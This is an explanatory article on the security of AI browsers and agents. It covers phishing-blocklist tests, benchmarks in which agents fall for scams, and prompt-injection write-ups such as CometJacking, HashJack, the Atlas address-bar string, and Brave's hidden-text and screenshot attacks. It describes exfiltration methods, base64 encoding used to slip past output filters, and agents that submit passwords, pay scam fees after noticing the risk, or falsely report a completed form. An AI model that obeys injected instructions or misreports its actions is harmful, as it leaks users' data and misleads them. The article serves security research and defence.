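Paloma Perlov, a researcher at the browser security company LayerX, tested how well AI browsers block phishing pages. Perlov's team opened the 100 most recent phishing pages reported on sites such as OpenPhish and PhishTank in five browsers and recorded which ones each browser stopped. After OpenAI released Atlas in October, LayerX tested it on 103 malicious pages and found that it stopped six. LayerX published the result alongside a description of an attack on ChatGPT's memory.

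| Browser | Pages stopped | Pages let through | Let through, relative to Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 53–54% | 46–47% | 0.9 |
| Chrome | 47% | 53% | 1.0 |
| Dia | 46% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Comet | 7% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Genspark | 7% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Atlas | 5.8% | 94.2% | 1.8 |

Dia and Genspark are also AI browsers. Edge has two figures because LayerX gave 54% in its first report and 53% in its second.

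LayerX concluded that Atlas users were "up to 90% more exposed" to phishing than users of Chrome and Edge, but the figures in the table don't give that number directly. Atlas let through 94.2% of the pages, Chrome 53% and Edge 47%, so Atlas let through 78% more pages than Chrome and 100% more than Edge.

The 90% figure probably comes from comparing the share of phishing pages each browser stopped. Atlas stopped 5.8% and Edge 53%, so Atlas stopped 89% fewer. The first report's claim that Comet was "up to 85%" more vulnerable than Chrome fits the same calculation, since Comet stopped 7% and Chrome 47%, which is 85% fewer. But stopping 89% fewer pages isn't the same as being 89% more exposed. If one browser stops 1% of phishing pages and another stops 10%, the first stops 90% fewer, but its users meet only 10% more phishing pages.

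The gap is real however LayerX expresses it. With a sample of 100 pages, chance alone could move a figure like Chrome's by about ten percentage points either way, far too little to explain the difference between 47% and 7%. But chance could easily explain the difference between Comet and Atlas, so the test doesn't show that Atlas was the worst. The scores for ordinary browsers also depend heavily on which pages the tester picks. In an older test by the British consumer organisation Which?, Chrome on Windows stopped 28% of phishing sites and Edge stopped 82%.

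LayerX measured whether browsers blocked addresses. It didn't ask any agent to log in or buy something, so its figures don't measure an agent's judgement. Atlas's agent might have refused to type a password into many of the 97 pages that loaded, or it might have typed one into all of them. The "94% failure rate" mostly reflects whether a company had connected its browser to a blocklist, though it is easy to misread as a finding about AI.

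Weak phishing protection is much easier to fix than prompt injection. Dia's results agreed with Chrome's on 97% of the pages, and LayerX inferred that Dia's makers had fully adopted Google's Safe Browsing list. Comet and Genspark never showed Safe Browsing's red warning. The few pages they stopped had faulty security certificates, which any browser based on Google's Chromium code detects.

Guardio, however, had written that Safe Browsing was active in Comet. LayerX has the better evidence, because it tested pages that were on Google's list and Comet loaded them. Google had flagged neither of Guardio's pages, the new shop and the Wells Fargo page, so Comet would have loaded both with or without the list. Comet's settings may have caused the confusion, since LayerX found that they showed standard Safe Browsing protection as switched on.

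For the same reason, a working list would not have changed either of Guardio's results. Scammers can put up a new site in minutes, faster than lists are updated. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. LayerX drew its sample from pages that someone had already reported, so its test probably overstated how well the lists work. An AI browser needs both a list of known sites and an agent that can recognise the others.

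### Refining a phishing page against Comet

In March 2026 Guardio published a second study of Comet, which tested the agent's judgement against an adaptive attacker. In *AgenticBlabbering*, Chen describes intercepting the traffic between a copy of Comet and Perplexity's servers. The traffic included the agent's running account of what it saw, planned to do and found suspicious, in more detail than Comet showed the user.

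Guardio then connected this to a program that wrote phishing pages. Each time, the user asked Comet to log in to an account with a pet supply store and submit a refund form. The first page was deliberately crude, and Comet refused and warned of phishing. The program read the agent's objections, rewrote the page to answer them and tried again. Comet rejected the second and third versions as well, on narrower grounds each time. It accepted the fourth, entered the user's credentials and private details, and reported that it had submitted the refund form, although the site had no such form. The whole process took less than four minutes.

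The three refusals count in Comet's favour. In August 2025 it sometimes paid a shop with a visibly wrong logo and address, but by March it was refusing pages with only slight flaws. However, the tests used different sites and tasks, so they are weak evidence that Perplexity had improved the agent.

Comet rejected the first page, so a single test would have been misleading, as with the misspelled warning in the audit. But an attacker can install Comet as easily as a customer can, and can practise on that copy for as long as necessary without alerting a victim. Scammers can't practise on people in the same way, because they learn little about why one person wasn't fooled, and the next may react differently.

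Guardio's evidence isn't enough to support its further claim that once such a page works, "it works on everyone" who uses the same agent. Guardio reports one complete run and no repeated trials of the final page, and in its shop test Comet had reacted differently to the same site on different occasions. A page that succeeded once might therefore fail on the next user. An attacker could deal with this by testing each version many times and releasing only one that nearly always worked.

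Guardio advises AI browser makers to have the agent stop without explaining why. This would deprive the attacker of useful feedback, but it would also leave an honest user wondering why the agent had abandoned the task. The attacker could still work by trial and error, because they would see whether the agent had stopped. An attack might then take forty rounds instead of four, which would be some improvement, but an attacker who can retry at almost no expense would still succeed.

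The intercepted traffic also showed that Comet's agent regularly sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers. These can include an inbox or an invoice, and Guardio found that anyone with the full link to one could open it without logging in.

### How often newer agents fall for scams

Guardio's two studies show that Comet could fail, but they don't show how often. During 2026 several groups measured failure rates on newer models and found rates from about 2% to 77%, depending largely on what the agent had to notice. These groups tested models in simulated settings, not AI browsers on sale, so their results leave out the effect of any confirmation step or address list that a product might add.

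Wu and colleagues came closest to repeating Guardio's shop test on a large scale. They collected scam sites reported by victims and authorities, and built working copies of 363 of them on their own machines. Each copy showed a clear sign of the fraud before the last step, such as a fee larger than the payout it was supposed to release. The researchers had to add this sign to about half the copies. They then gave ordinary requests to agents built on six models, with the site already open, as in Guardio's test. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna went through with the scam in 11% of tasks, the lowest rate, and those using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 35%, the highest.

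The agents went along with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers may have trained these models to protect secrets more carefully than money, although the study doesn't examine how the models were made.

Agents completed the scam in 492 cases, and in 220 of these the agent had already mentioned a specific risk. One agent noted that withdrawing a 100-rouble bonus would cost 200 roubles, then made the payment anyway. Agents that raised a concern and carried on nearly always gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it.

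When asked whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the same models recognised 97% of the scams and wrongly accused at most 9% of the legitimate sites. They also recognised 95% of the sites that had fooled them earlier. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the agents had noticed the same signs while working, since a question about scams prompts a model to look for those signs. But it suggests that the agents mostly failed to use an ability they had.

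Meller reports that 1Password tested eight models in 30 workplace scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best safety score, 92%, but in one scenario it opened a link to a shared document, took the user's password from the vault and submitted it to an imitation login page. After submitting the password, it correctly told the user that the address was fake and explained how to tell.

Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *CredLeakBench* than the low figure for passwords in *ScamWorld*. They gave seven models a link and asked them to log in to a named service. When the link was a trap, the share of cases in which a model gave away account information ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The most likely reason for the higher rates is the location of the warning sign, which was in the text of the page in *ScamWorld*. The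 pages in *CredLeakBench* usually looked right, so the agent had to examine the address or the connection. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely do this unless told to.

Their definition of a trap is broad, however. One of the eight types used the service's correct address over an unencrypted connection, which is dangerous because others might intercept the data, but isn't phishing in the usual sense. Claude Opus 4.8 logged in 90.6% of the time in these cases. Excluding them would lower its overall login rate from 31.2% to about 23%.

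A second part of the study resembles Guardio's Wells Fargo test. The user asked the agent to sort an inbox and said nothing about logging in. Every model gave information to a phisher at least occasionally. Opus 4.8 did so in only 1.8% of cases, but it failed to log in for 88.3% of the genuine messages. Ahmed and colleagues count these as false refusals, which seems harsh because someone who wants an inbox sorted may not want the agent signing in to accounts because of an email.

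Results for one kind of fraud don't carry over well to another. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reported on 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. Only Claude Opus never bought the obviously fake deal, but *CredLeakBench* suggests that Opus isn't safe to use with a password vault.

Simple instructions helped a lot in all three larger studies. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and to check before paying or sharing details. The three models they tested had fallen for about 25% of the scams on average. The added sentence lowered that rate by 24 percentage points and the completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. Ahmed and colleagues gave the models each service's official address and told them to compare. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine logins.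 1Password wrote a 1,200-word guide to recognising threats, which raised all eight models' safety scores to between 95% and 99%. The company wrote both the guide and the test, so the gain might be smaller on someone else's scenarios.

A browser maker could easily include such instructions in every prompt without involving the user. They may protect less in practice than in these studies, because the scam pages did not change when the agent became more careful. Guardio's program rewrote its page after each refusal, and none of the three groups tested whether a warned agent could resist a page revised in this way.

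## Web addresses that carry instructions to the agent

The attacks described so far depended on what the agent read on a page or in an email. In three reports from October and November 2025, researchers put the attacker's instructions in a web address instead. LayerX used this method against Comet, and the AI security company NeuralTrust used it against Atlas. Cato Networks, a network security company, used it against Comet and the assistants in Microsoft's Edge and Google's Chrome.

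The attacks use different parts of an address. Given the address https://shop.example/shoes?colour=red#reviews, the browser contacts shop.example and asks for the page "/shoes". The text after the question mark is a parameter, a named value that the server uses to decide what to send back, in this case red shoes. The text after the # sign is the fragment, which the browser doesn't send to the website and normally uses only to scroll to the right part of the page. Whoever writes a link can put almost anything in the parameter or the fragment.

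### CometJacking

Perplexity lets a link open a conversation with its assistant. The link's parameters contain the question, so clicking the link has the same effect as typing the question. LayerX found that Comet treated this text as the user's request even when a stranger had written the link. An attacker could email a user a link containing a request for that user's private data. LayerX named the attack CometJacking.

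A second parameter, "collection", affected where the assistant looked for its answer. When LayerX gave it any value Comet didn't recognise, the assistant read from its memory of the user instead of searching the web. If the user had asked Comet to rewrite an email or schedule a meeting, the assistant could retrieve the email's text or the meeting's details. It could also use connectors, which are links the user has authorised between Comet and services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. Brave's Reddit attack had to open Gmail in the browser and read the screen, but an attack through a connector could skip that step.

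According to LayerX, Perplexity normally kept this memory separate from page content, so the assistant could not use it when summarising a page. The attack avoided this protection because it began as a conversation with the assistant, where consulting the memory was normal.

Perplexity checked outgoing data for sensitive information, so LayerX used its link to instruct the assistant to convert the data to base64, then write and run a short program that sent the result to LayerX's server. Base64 represents any data using 64 common characters. It turns "alice@example.com" into "YWxpY2VAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20=", which a check for the format of an email address would miss because it has no @ sign or domain name. The conversion uses no password, so the attacker can reverse it instantly.

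Perplexity could decode base64 before checking outgoing data, but a language model can disguise text in many other ways, such as by spelling it backwards or replacing each letter with a number. Lasso's researchers exploited the same weakness with incoming text when they got encoded instructions past BrowseSafe. A rule that stopped the assistant from sending anything to an unfamiliar server after reading private data would be harder to evade, because it would apply regardless of the data's form.

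LayerX built one link that copied the user's emails and another that copied calendar invitations. It doesn't say how often either worked. It also warns that an attacker could obtain passwords, send emails in the user's name or search a company's shared files, but it describes no tests of these attacks.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August 2025. Perplexity saw no security impact in the report and marked it "Not Applicable", but acknowledged the flaw after LayerX published in October. By 7 October, a spokesperson had told TIME that the report was poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had "later identified the issue independently and patched it" (Perrigo, 2025, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*). The spokesperson gave no date for the patch, and LayerX doesn't report testing it.

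The spokesperson also said nobody had exploited the flaw. Perplexity can judge this better than outsiders because the assistant's conversations run on its servers, but it didn't explain how it had checked.

Poor wording may have contributed to the rejection, but it probably wasn't the only cause. On 19 August, Bugcrowd, which handles Perplexity's bug reports, had closed Cato's report of a different working attack with the same label and for the same reason. Perplexity later admitted mishandling that report. It also closed another LayerX report, on an attack named BioShocking, without a fix, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*.

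### A malformed address in Atlas

Atlas had a single box at the top of the window for both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. When the user pressed Enter, the browser checked whether the text was a valid address and, if so, opened the page. Most browsers send any other text to a search engine, but Atlas sent it to ChatGPT as a prompt by default, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*.

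NeuralTrust's Martí Jordà wrote a string that looked like a web address to a person but that Atlas did not accept as one. It began with "https:" and something resembling a domain name, but a small error, such as a space after the first slash, made it invalid. The rest contained instructions in plain English, joined by plus signs to look like the end of a long link. Atlas passed the whole string to ChatGPT, which followed the instructions and opened NeuralTrust's website instead of the one at the start of the string.

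Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, argues that Atlas gives the string more trust than it would give the same words on a web page. Training the model to favour the user's words and scanning pages for injections are the usual defences, and both depend on knowing which text came from the user. Once Atlas had labelled the string as the user's prompt, the training would make the model more likely to obey it, and a filter for web pages would not check it.

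However, Jordà didn't measure the difference. The report says in one place that the instructions receive fewer safety checks and in another that they "may". Getting Atlas to open a harmless website doesn't show that the checks differ, because Atlas might have opened the same site on a web page's instructions. A better test would have put the same harmful request in a web address and on a web page, then compared how often Atlas carried it out.

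The attack also requires the user to copy the string and paste it into the box, as Tangermann notes in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI's New AI Browser*. Jordà suggests that an attacker could put the string behind a "Copy link" button so that the user doesn't see it before pasting. The full text then appears in the box, where the user could read it before pressing Enter, though few people read to the end of a long link.

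Jordà describes two possible uses. In the first, the string opens a copy of Google's login page that steals the user's password, which requires little more than the demonstration did. The second, deleting the user's Excel files from Google Drive, is much less certain to work. Only paying subscribers had agent mode, which could act on websites, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes say the company trained ChatGPT to ask before many important actions. NeuralTrust doesn't report trying a deletion, so it's unclear whether Atlas would have asked first, or whether a string claiming that the user had already approved would have stopped it from asking.

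NeuralTrust found the flaw and published it on the same day, 24 October 2025, three days after Atlas launched. This gave OpenAI no time to fix it first, whereas Brave, LayerX and Cato all reported their findings privately before publishing. OpenAI didn't answer a request for comment from The Register, according to Tangermann. On 22 October, two days before NeuralTrust published, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, had called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem". News coverage, including an article in The Hacker News (2025), quoted this earlier statement.

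Atlas's release notes up to March 2026 don't mention malformed addresses. Two changes may have reduced the risk by accident. In November OpenAI let users choose Google as their default search engine, and in January it added an automatic mode that picks ChatGPT or Google depending on what the user enters. A malformed address sent to Google would only produce a page of search results. OpenAI also gave the agent its own clipboard on 28 October, but that wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the user did the pasting. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, since several entries in the notes say only "bug fixes". Outsiders can no longer check, because Atlas has been withdrawn.

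### HashJack

Cato's attack used the fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign. Hurley (2025) reports in *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL* that Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the company, decided to try a long address after previously tricking language models with long stories. When a user asks an assistant about the open page, the browser usually includes the page's address in the prompt. Some browsers included the fragment too, so the model also read whatever the writer of the link had put there.

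An attacker could take a real bank's address, add instructions after the # sign and send out the link, which would still open the bank's own page. If the user then asked the assistant a question, the answer could include a false security warning with the attacker's phone number. The attack Brave described needed a site that accepted comments, but this method works with almost any site and doesn't require the attacker to change anything on it.

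F5's *HashJack attack targets AI browsers and agentic AI systems* traces the flaw to an old assumption that text after the # sign, called the fragment, is safe because it never leaves the browser. The bank can't detect the attack because the browser doesn't send it the fragment, so nothing appears in its server logs. The fragment does leave the browser in this attack, contrary to what Simonovich (2025) says in *HashJack*, because it is part of the prompt sent to the AI company's servers. That company can therefore look for instructions hidden in the fragment.

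Simonovich tried six kinds of harm on demonstration sites. In five of them, the assistant only had to display something false, such as a fake login link, invented stock market news, a changed dose on a medicine's page, or instructions that would weaken the security of a home device. In the sixth, a user who had been looking at bank transactions asked about a loan. Following instructions in the fragment, Comet opened the attacker's address in the background with the user's account number, transactions and contact details added to the end. Trail of Bits had used the same method to leak emails before Comet launched.

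| Assistant | Harms that worked | Reported to maker | Maker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | All six | 30 July 2025 | Closed as "Not Applicable" on 19 August, rated critical on 10 October, final fix on 18 November |
| Copilot for Edge | Five, but Edge asked for confirmation before opening links | 20 August | Confirmed on 12 September, fix reported on 27 October |
| Gemini for Chrome | Five, but Chrome often turned links into Google searches | 23 August | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" on 3 October |
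| Claude for Chrome | None | – | – |
| Atlas | None | – | – |

Cato doesn't say how many times it ran each test. The result for Claude for Chrome is still fairly strong, because Simonovich told Help Net Security (*New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*) that the extension has no direct access to the fragment. Anthropic had also tested instructions in address text and tab titles before release. The result for Atlas is weaker, because Simonovich says only that the same prompts didn't work and gives no reason. Different wording might have worked.

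### How the three makers answered Cato

Perplexity took 111 days to finish its fix, and Microsoft took 68 days to report one. Much of Perplexity's delay was unrelated to the difficulty of the repair. Cato couldn't reach the company, so it went through Bugcrowd, which closed the case. After Cato sent more examples, Bugcrowd reopened the case and marked the attack as reproducible on 21 August. Nothing more happened for seven weeks. Perplexity had put in a first fix within two days when Brave reported its Reddit attack, only five days before Cato's first report.

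Microsoft said it had fully resolved the problem and had also looked for similar attacks. Simonovich doesn't say how either company fixed it, and how long a fix lasts depends on the method. F5 recommends removing the fragment before the address reaches the model, which takes one line of code and stops the attack whatever its wording. A filter that looks for instructions in the fragment could miss a new wording, as Comet's earlier defences did.

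Google declined to treat HashJack as a security flaw. Simonovich told Help Net Security that Google doesn't count control over a model's output as a vulnerability, even when the output is misleading or harmful, and that it regards the attack as social engineering, which deceives a person without breaking any technical barrier. Google accepted only that Chrome sometimes failed to turn a link into a search, and rated that a minor bug.

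The link in this attack opens the real site, so people can't protect themselves by checking the address, as they do with phishing. The false warning appears in the browser's own panel, where users have no reason to suspect that a stranger wrote part of it. Google has a point that Gemini didn't send anyone's data anywhere in the tests, and that an attacker who can get someone to click a link could link to a phishing page instead. But its reasoning works only for an assistant that can't act by itself. In Comet, the same trick leaked bank details, and Perplexity eventually rated it critical.

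### Trust by input channel

In all three attacks, the product's trust in text depended on how the text arrived. Comet treated a question in a link as the user's own, and Atlas did the same with anything in its address box. HashJack is slightly different because the fragment accompanied the user's question instead of replacing it. The fragment was part of the browser's description of the page, which reliably identified the open page but included text an attacker had written at the end of the address.

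Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, attributes CometJacking to language models' inability to separate commands from data. That explanation fits HashJack fairly well, because the model treated background information as an instruction. It doesn't fully explain CometJacking or the Atlas attack. Comet and Atlas labelled the attacker's text as the user's request before the model received it, so even a model that could perfectly distinguish users' text from web page text would have followed it.

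Some of the defences that Brave and Perplexity proposed would fail for the same reason. Separating the user's words from the page's content doesn't help if the attacker's text is treated as the user's. BrowseSafe, as published, checks what the agent's tools bring back from pages and emails, so it would not check a request that arrived in a link. Comparing each action with the user's request could have caught the HashJack leak, since answering a question about loans doesn't require contacting an unknown server. In CometJacking, though, the request itself was to send the emails to LayerX's server, so the action would have matched it.

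But developers can fix these flaws with ordinary code, which nobody has managed to do for injections in page text. Comet could put a link's question in the chat box and wait for the user to press Enter. It could also return an error for an unknown "collection" value. Jordà recommends that a browser refuse a malformed address instead of passing it to the model, and that users choose explicitly between opening a page and asking a question. Web developers learned a similar lesson long ago, when attackers wrote links that made websites act on behalf of signed-in users. CometJacking fits the prediction of LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, who told Perrigo that AI browsers would bring back "old kinds of attacks that have gone nearly extinct".

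| Attack | What the victim had to do | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| CometJacking | Click a link | Copied emails and calendar invitations |
| HashJack | Open a link to a real site, then ask the assistant a question | False answers in three assistants and leaked account data in Comet |
| Malformed address in Atlas | Copy a string, paste it into the address box and press Enter | Opened a website |

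CometJacking required the least from the victim and exposed the most. The victim had to have connected an email account or used the assistant for something private, as Perplexity encouraged people to do. According to LayerX, a page could silently redirect victims to the link, so they wouldn't have to click it. A news report that Schneier quotes says the attack needs no user interaction, but the victim still has to visit the page that redirects them.

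Simonovich thinks criminals are unlikely to use HashJack widely, because the victim has to ask the assistant something after opening the link. This becomes more likely as people get used to asking about every page they open, and an attacker can choose a page people tend to have questions about, such as one about loans. In the Atlas attack, the victim only has to paste an address, which is ordinary behavior, but the attacker first has to persuade them to copy a link instead of clicking it.

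## Screenshots, page visits and invisible text: Brave's October reports on Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon

After its August report on Comet's page summaries, Brave tested three places besides a web address where a user may overlook an attacker's instructions: an image, the ordinary text of a page, and text that a page's styling makes invisible. On 21 October 2025, it reported successful attacks on Comet and on Fellou, another AI browser. It reported an attack on Opera Neon on 31 October, according to the index of its series *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing*. In each attack, the agent took private data from an account the user was logged in to and sent it to the researchers' server.

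| Browser | Where the instructions were | What the user did | What the agent leaked | Reported to maker | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Faint text in an image | Took a screenshot and asked about it | Email address of the Perplexity account | 1 October | Unconfirmed |
| Fellou | Visible text on a page | Asked the agent to open the page | Subject line of a recent email | 20 August | Unconfirmed |
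| Opera Neon | Invisible text in a page's HTML | Opened the page and asked for a summary | Email address of the Opera account | 14 October | Brave's retest on 21 October found the attack no longer worked |

### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

Comet users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an image with instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background. Most people would miss the text, but software can read it from even slight differences in the pixels' colour values.

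Willison describes the demonstration in a post also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. The picture showed a yellow wall with wooden shutters, and the user asked who the author was. The agent followed the hidden text and went to the user's Perplexity account page to find the email address, then to a page on the researchers' site with the email address added to the end of the URL. Trail of Bits had leaked emails the same way in April.

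Brave couldn't tell how Comet extracted the words, because Comet is not open source. Comet may have used a separate text-recognition program or sent the picture straight to a model that can read images. The method affects how Perplexity could repair the flaw. With a separate program, the browser could check the text or mark it as untrusted before the model received it. If the model reads the picture itself, a detector like BrowseSafe has no text to check beforehand.

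Brave told Perplexity on 2 October, a day after reporting the flaw, that it intended to publish. In August, Brave had waited to publish until its attack seemed to have stopped working. This time it published after 20 days without saying whether Perplexity had fixed anything, which Willison also found unclear. The day after publication, Perplexity's security team published a post that called malicious prompt injection unsolved, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

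### Visiting a page in Fellou

Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions, so Brave's researchers put theirs in visible text on a web page. The user only had to ask the agent to go to the page. Fellou sent the page's text to its model along with the user's request, and the agent opened Gmail, read the subject line of a recent email and sent it to the researchers' site as part of a web address.

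Chaikin and Sahib were surprised that merely opening a page in Fellou sent the page's content to the model. An agent that works in a loop does this because the model needs to see each new page to decide what to do next. But a request to open one page requires no further decision, so Fellou could have opened it with ordinary code, as any browser does when someone types an address, without sending the content to the model.

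The demonstration also suggests that an attacker doesn't have to guess the user's request correctly. The researchers wrote their instructions for a user who asked for a summary, but the agent followed them even though this user hadn't asked for one. The user could see the text, but that didn't help much because the agent started acting on it as soon as the page loaded.

Brave reported the flaw to Fellou on the day it published its first Comet report, and published this one 62 days later. Chaikin and Sahib don't mention a reply from the company or a fix.

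### Invisible text in Opera Neon

Text on a web page is invisible when its opacity is set to zero, but it remains in the HTML. Chaikin and Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* describes a page with instructions hidden this way. When the user asked for a summary, Neon processed all of the HTML, including the hidden instructions. The agent then opened the user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to the researchers' server.

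Chaikin and Sahib warn that the same attack could obtain card details if the user were logged in to a bank. It might not work on every bank's site, because Opera (2025) had said earlier in October that it blocked the agent from high-risk pages such as banking sites, though the block evidently didn't cover Opera's own account page. Neither Brave nor Opera reports testing the attack against a blocked page.

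A browser can detect which text is invisible, so Opera could have removed it before sending the page to the model. That would have stopped the Neon exploit, but the Fellou attack used visible text and the Comet attack used a screenshot, so switching from one way of reading a page to another doesn't solve the problem.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) attributes these flaws to a common cause: agents discard information about the type and origin of each page element. A browser uses this information to limit what an element can do. For instance, a link can take the user to another page, but an element that only displays text can't send a request. Once an agent has turned the page into plain text or an image, these limits no longer apply, and text in a display-only element can lead the model to make a request.

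Iqbal built a system called INTACT that restores the limits. It shows the model one element at a time and allows only the actions that element permits, so text in one element can't direct the agent to click on another. It also asks the user before acting on content from a third party. Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 real web pages. 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, and even then the agent could only ask the user for permission. With a conventional agent, 73.1% got through. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

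However, Iqbal assumed that the site's owner was honest and considered only attacks within a single page. In the Fellou and Neon attacks, the attacker owned the page and sent the agent to other sites. Iqbal's results therefore don't show whether INTACT would have stopped those attacks.

### How Opera handled the report

Brave reported the Neon flaw through Bugcrowd late on 14 October and said it planned to publish on 21 October. Opera says its system rejected the report as a placeholder because it lacked detailed written steps for reproducing the attack, although it included a detailed proof of concept. Chaikin and Sahib write that Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" on 17 October, then told them three days later that it had done so by accident. The two accounts are compatible, but Opera partly blames how Brave wrote the report.

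At about 11:30 UTC on 20 October, the day before Brave planned to publish, Opera's staff found the report during a routine manual check of rejected submissions. Five hours later, Opera asked Brave to delay publication, and Brave agreed. Opera had a fix in place by 22:17, and the researchers confirmed early the next morning that their attack no longer worked. Opera published its account on 23 October, eight days before Brave's.

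Opera says it dealt with the attack "on the same day", which is true if counted from when its staff found Brave's report in a manual check. Neon's users were exposed for six days after Brave filed the report, though the fix took less than 11 hours. If the check had happened two days later, Brave might well have published while the attack still worked.

Opera doesn't explain what it changed. It says it considered separating the user's request more clearly from the page's content, as Brave had recommended in August. Neon is closed source, so Brave could check the fix only by retrying the attack. Chaikin and Sahib say only that the flaw "appears to be patched".

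### What a 10% success rate means

Opera rated the flaw as low risk. Its staff reproduced the attack only 10% of the time and judged it complex, because an attacker had to lure the user to a particular page and the user then had to give the right command. Opera also said that Neon had built-in protections, and concluded that the attack "could not pose a consistent threat to large numbers" of users.

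If each attempt at an attack has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, someone who checks a bug report by running the attack once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. A tester who tries it five times still has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing it fail every time. A tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and 44 for a 99% chance.

The same rate gives an attacker fairly predictable results across many users. If 10,000 users open the page and ask for a summary, about 1,000 of them lose their data, and the total would usually fall between about 940 and 1,060. Opera is right that the attack was unreliable against any one person, but an attacker who puts instructions on a web page is usually targeting many people.

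Neon processes requests differently depending on which AI model it selects for the task. Opera had earlier presented this unpredictability as a defence, saying it made an attack harder to replicate reliably. But it also makes the attack harder for Opera's testers to find, and they need to see it work before they can fix the flaw.

Neon's choice of models is another reason to doubt that attempts are independent. If Brave's text always fooled one model and never the others, a tester who repeated the same request 29 times might get the same model, and the same result, every time. Testers would have to vary the task and the model as well as repeat the attack. The estimate of 1,000 victims doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on the average success rate across all users.

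The average may not be 10%, since Opera doesn't say how many times it tried the attack. One success in 10 attempts would be consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Ten successes in 100 would narrow the range to roughly 5% to 18%. The rate also applies to one version of the attack, which an attacker could revise, as the program in *BrowseSafe++* did.

Retesting a fix takes as many attempts as finding the flaw. If the attack worked 10% of the time before the fix, five failures afterwards would be weak evidence that Opera had fixed anything. Brave doesn't say how many times it repeated the attack on 21 October, or how often the attack had worked in its own tests before the fix. If Brave's success rate was higher than Opera's, fewer attempts would have been enough.

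Opera also says that its security team performed "hundreds of pen-tests" (penetration tests, or simulated attacks) on Neon. The tests missed Brave's attack, which was simple and much like the one on Comet that Brave had published in August. If the team had tried it 100 times at a 10% success rate, the chance of every attempt failing would have been about 1 in 38,000, so the tests probably covered other attacks or tried each one only a few times. Opera hasn't published enough detail to tell, and AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* lists no published safety evaluations and no third-party testing.

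Opera's other reasons for the low rating vary in strength. Having to lure the user to the page is a real obstacle. Someone who posts a comment on Reddit normally can't make the text transparent, so the attack as Brave demonstrated it needed a page whose code the attacker controlled. The need for the "right command" is a weaker reason, because the command was only a request for a summary, one of the most common things people ask of these products.

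Opera could have made a better case for a low rating by pointing out that Neon had a limited number of early subscribers in October 2025. The demonstration also exposed only an email address. A low rating was defensible for these reasons until Opera let anyone subscribe in December.

### Brave's 2026 reports on Tabstack and Cotypist

Brave continued to test other companies' tools in 2026. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* covers Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets developers' software browse the web through a cloud agent, and Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the next words as someone types. Cotypist's model runs entirely on the user's machine. Brave chose the pair to test whether running the model locally prevents injection, and found that it doesn't.

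Brave asked Tabstack to summarise a page that contained invisible text. The agent instead opened a form on the researchers' site, filled it with the conversation so far and submitted it. Its reasoning log shows that it treated the form as a step towards the summary. Tabstack's setting for restricting the agent was off by default.

Instructions in a document on the user's computer made Cotypist suggest false text and the user's login details. Brave considers this less dangerous because Cotypist can't act by itself, and the user has to press Tab to accept a suggestion. Cotypist's developers confirmed the problem on 2 June, a day after Brave reported it, but Brave doesn't mention a fix.

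Mozilla confirmed the Tabstack flaw within a day of Brave's report on 13 May, and Brave verified the fix on 1 June. Unlike Opera, Mozilla published the design of its fix, in *Hardening AI Web Agents*. Software now checks each form before the agent can fill it in or submit it. The agent can use controls such as search boxes and date pickers, but it can't fill in free text or sensitive fields without approval. It can submit a search only to the host it is already on. Developers can exempt sites they trust or switch the protection off.

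These rules don't depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the hidden text won't get around them. But an attacker could disguise a form as a search box on their own site, where the rule about hosts wouldn't stop the agent from submitting it. Mozilla also checks where the data in a field came from, which might catch this, but it doesn't discuss the case. It also doesn't describe a similar check on the web addresses the agent opens, and data left Comet and Fellou through such addresses.

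Mozilla also now puts tags around web content and tells the model not to trust what is inside them. It calls this boundary "structural, not learned". The tags are structural, since ordinary code adds them every time, but whether the model follows that instruction still depends on its training, as it did with the page markers developers had tried before.

### How Brave secured its own agent

In December 2025 Brave released a browsing agent in Nightly, its test browser, according to Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025). By May 2026 the agent was available in every version of the browser, but users still had to turn it on in the experimental settings. In its announcement, Brave called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous". It pays double its usual bounty for security flaws in the feature.

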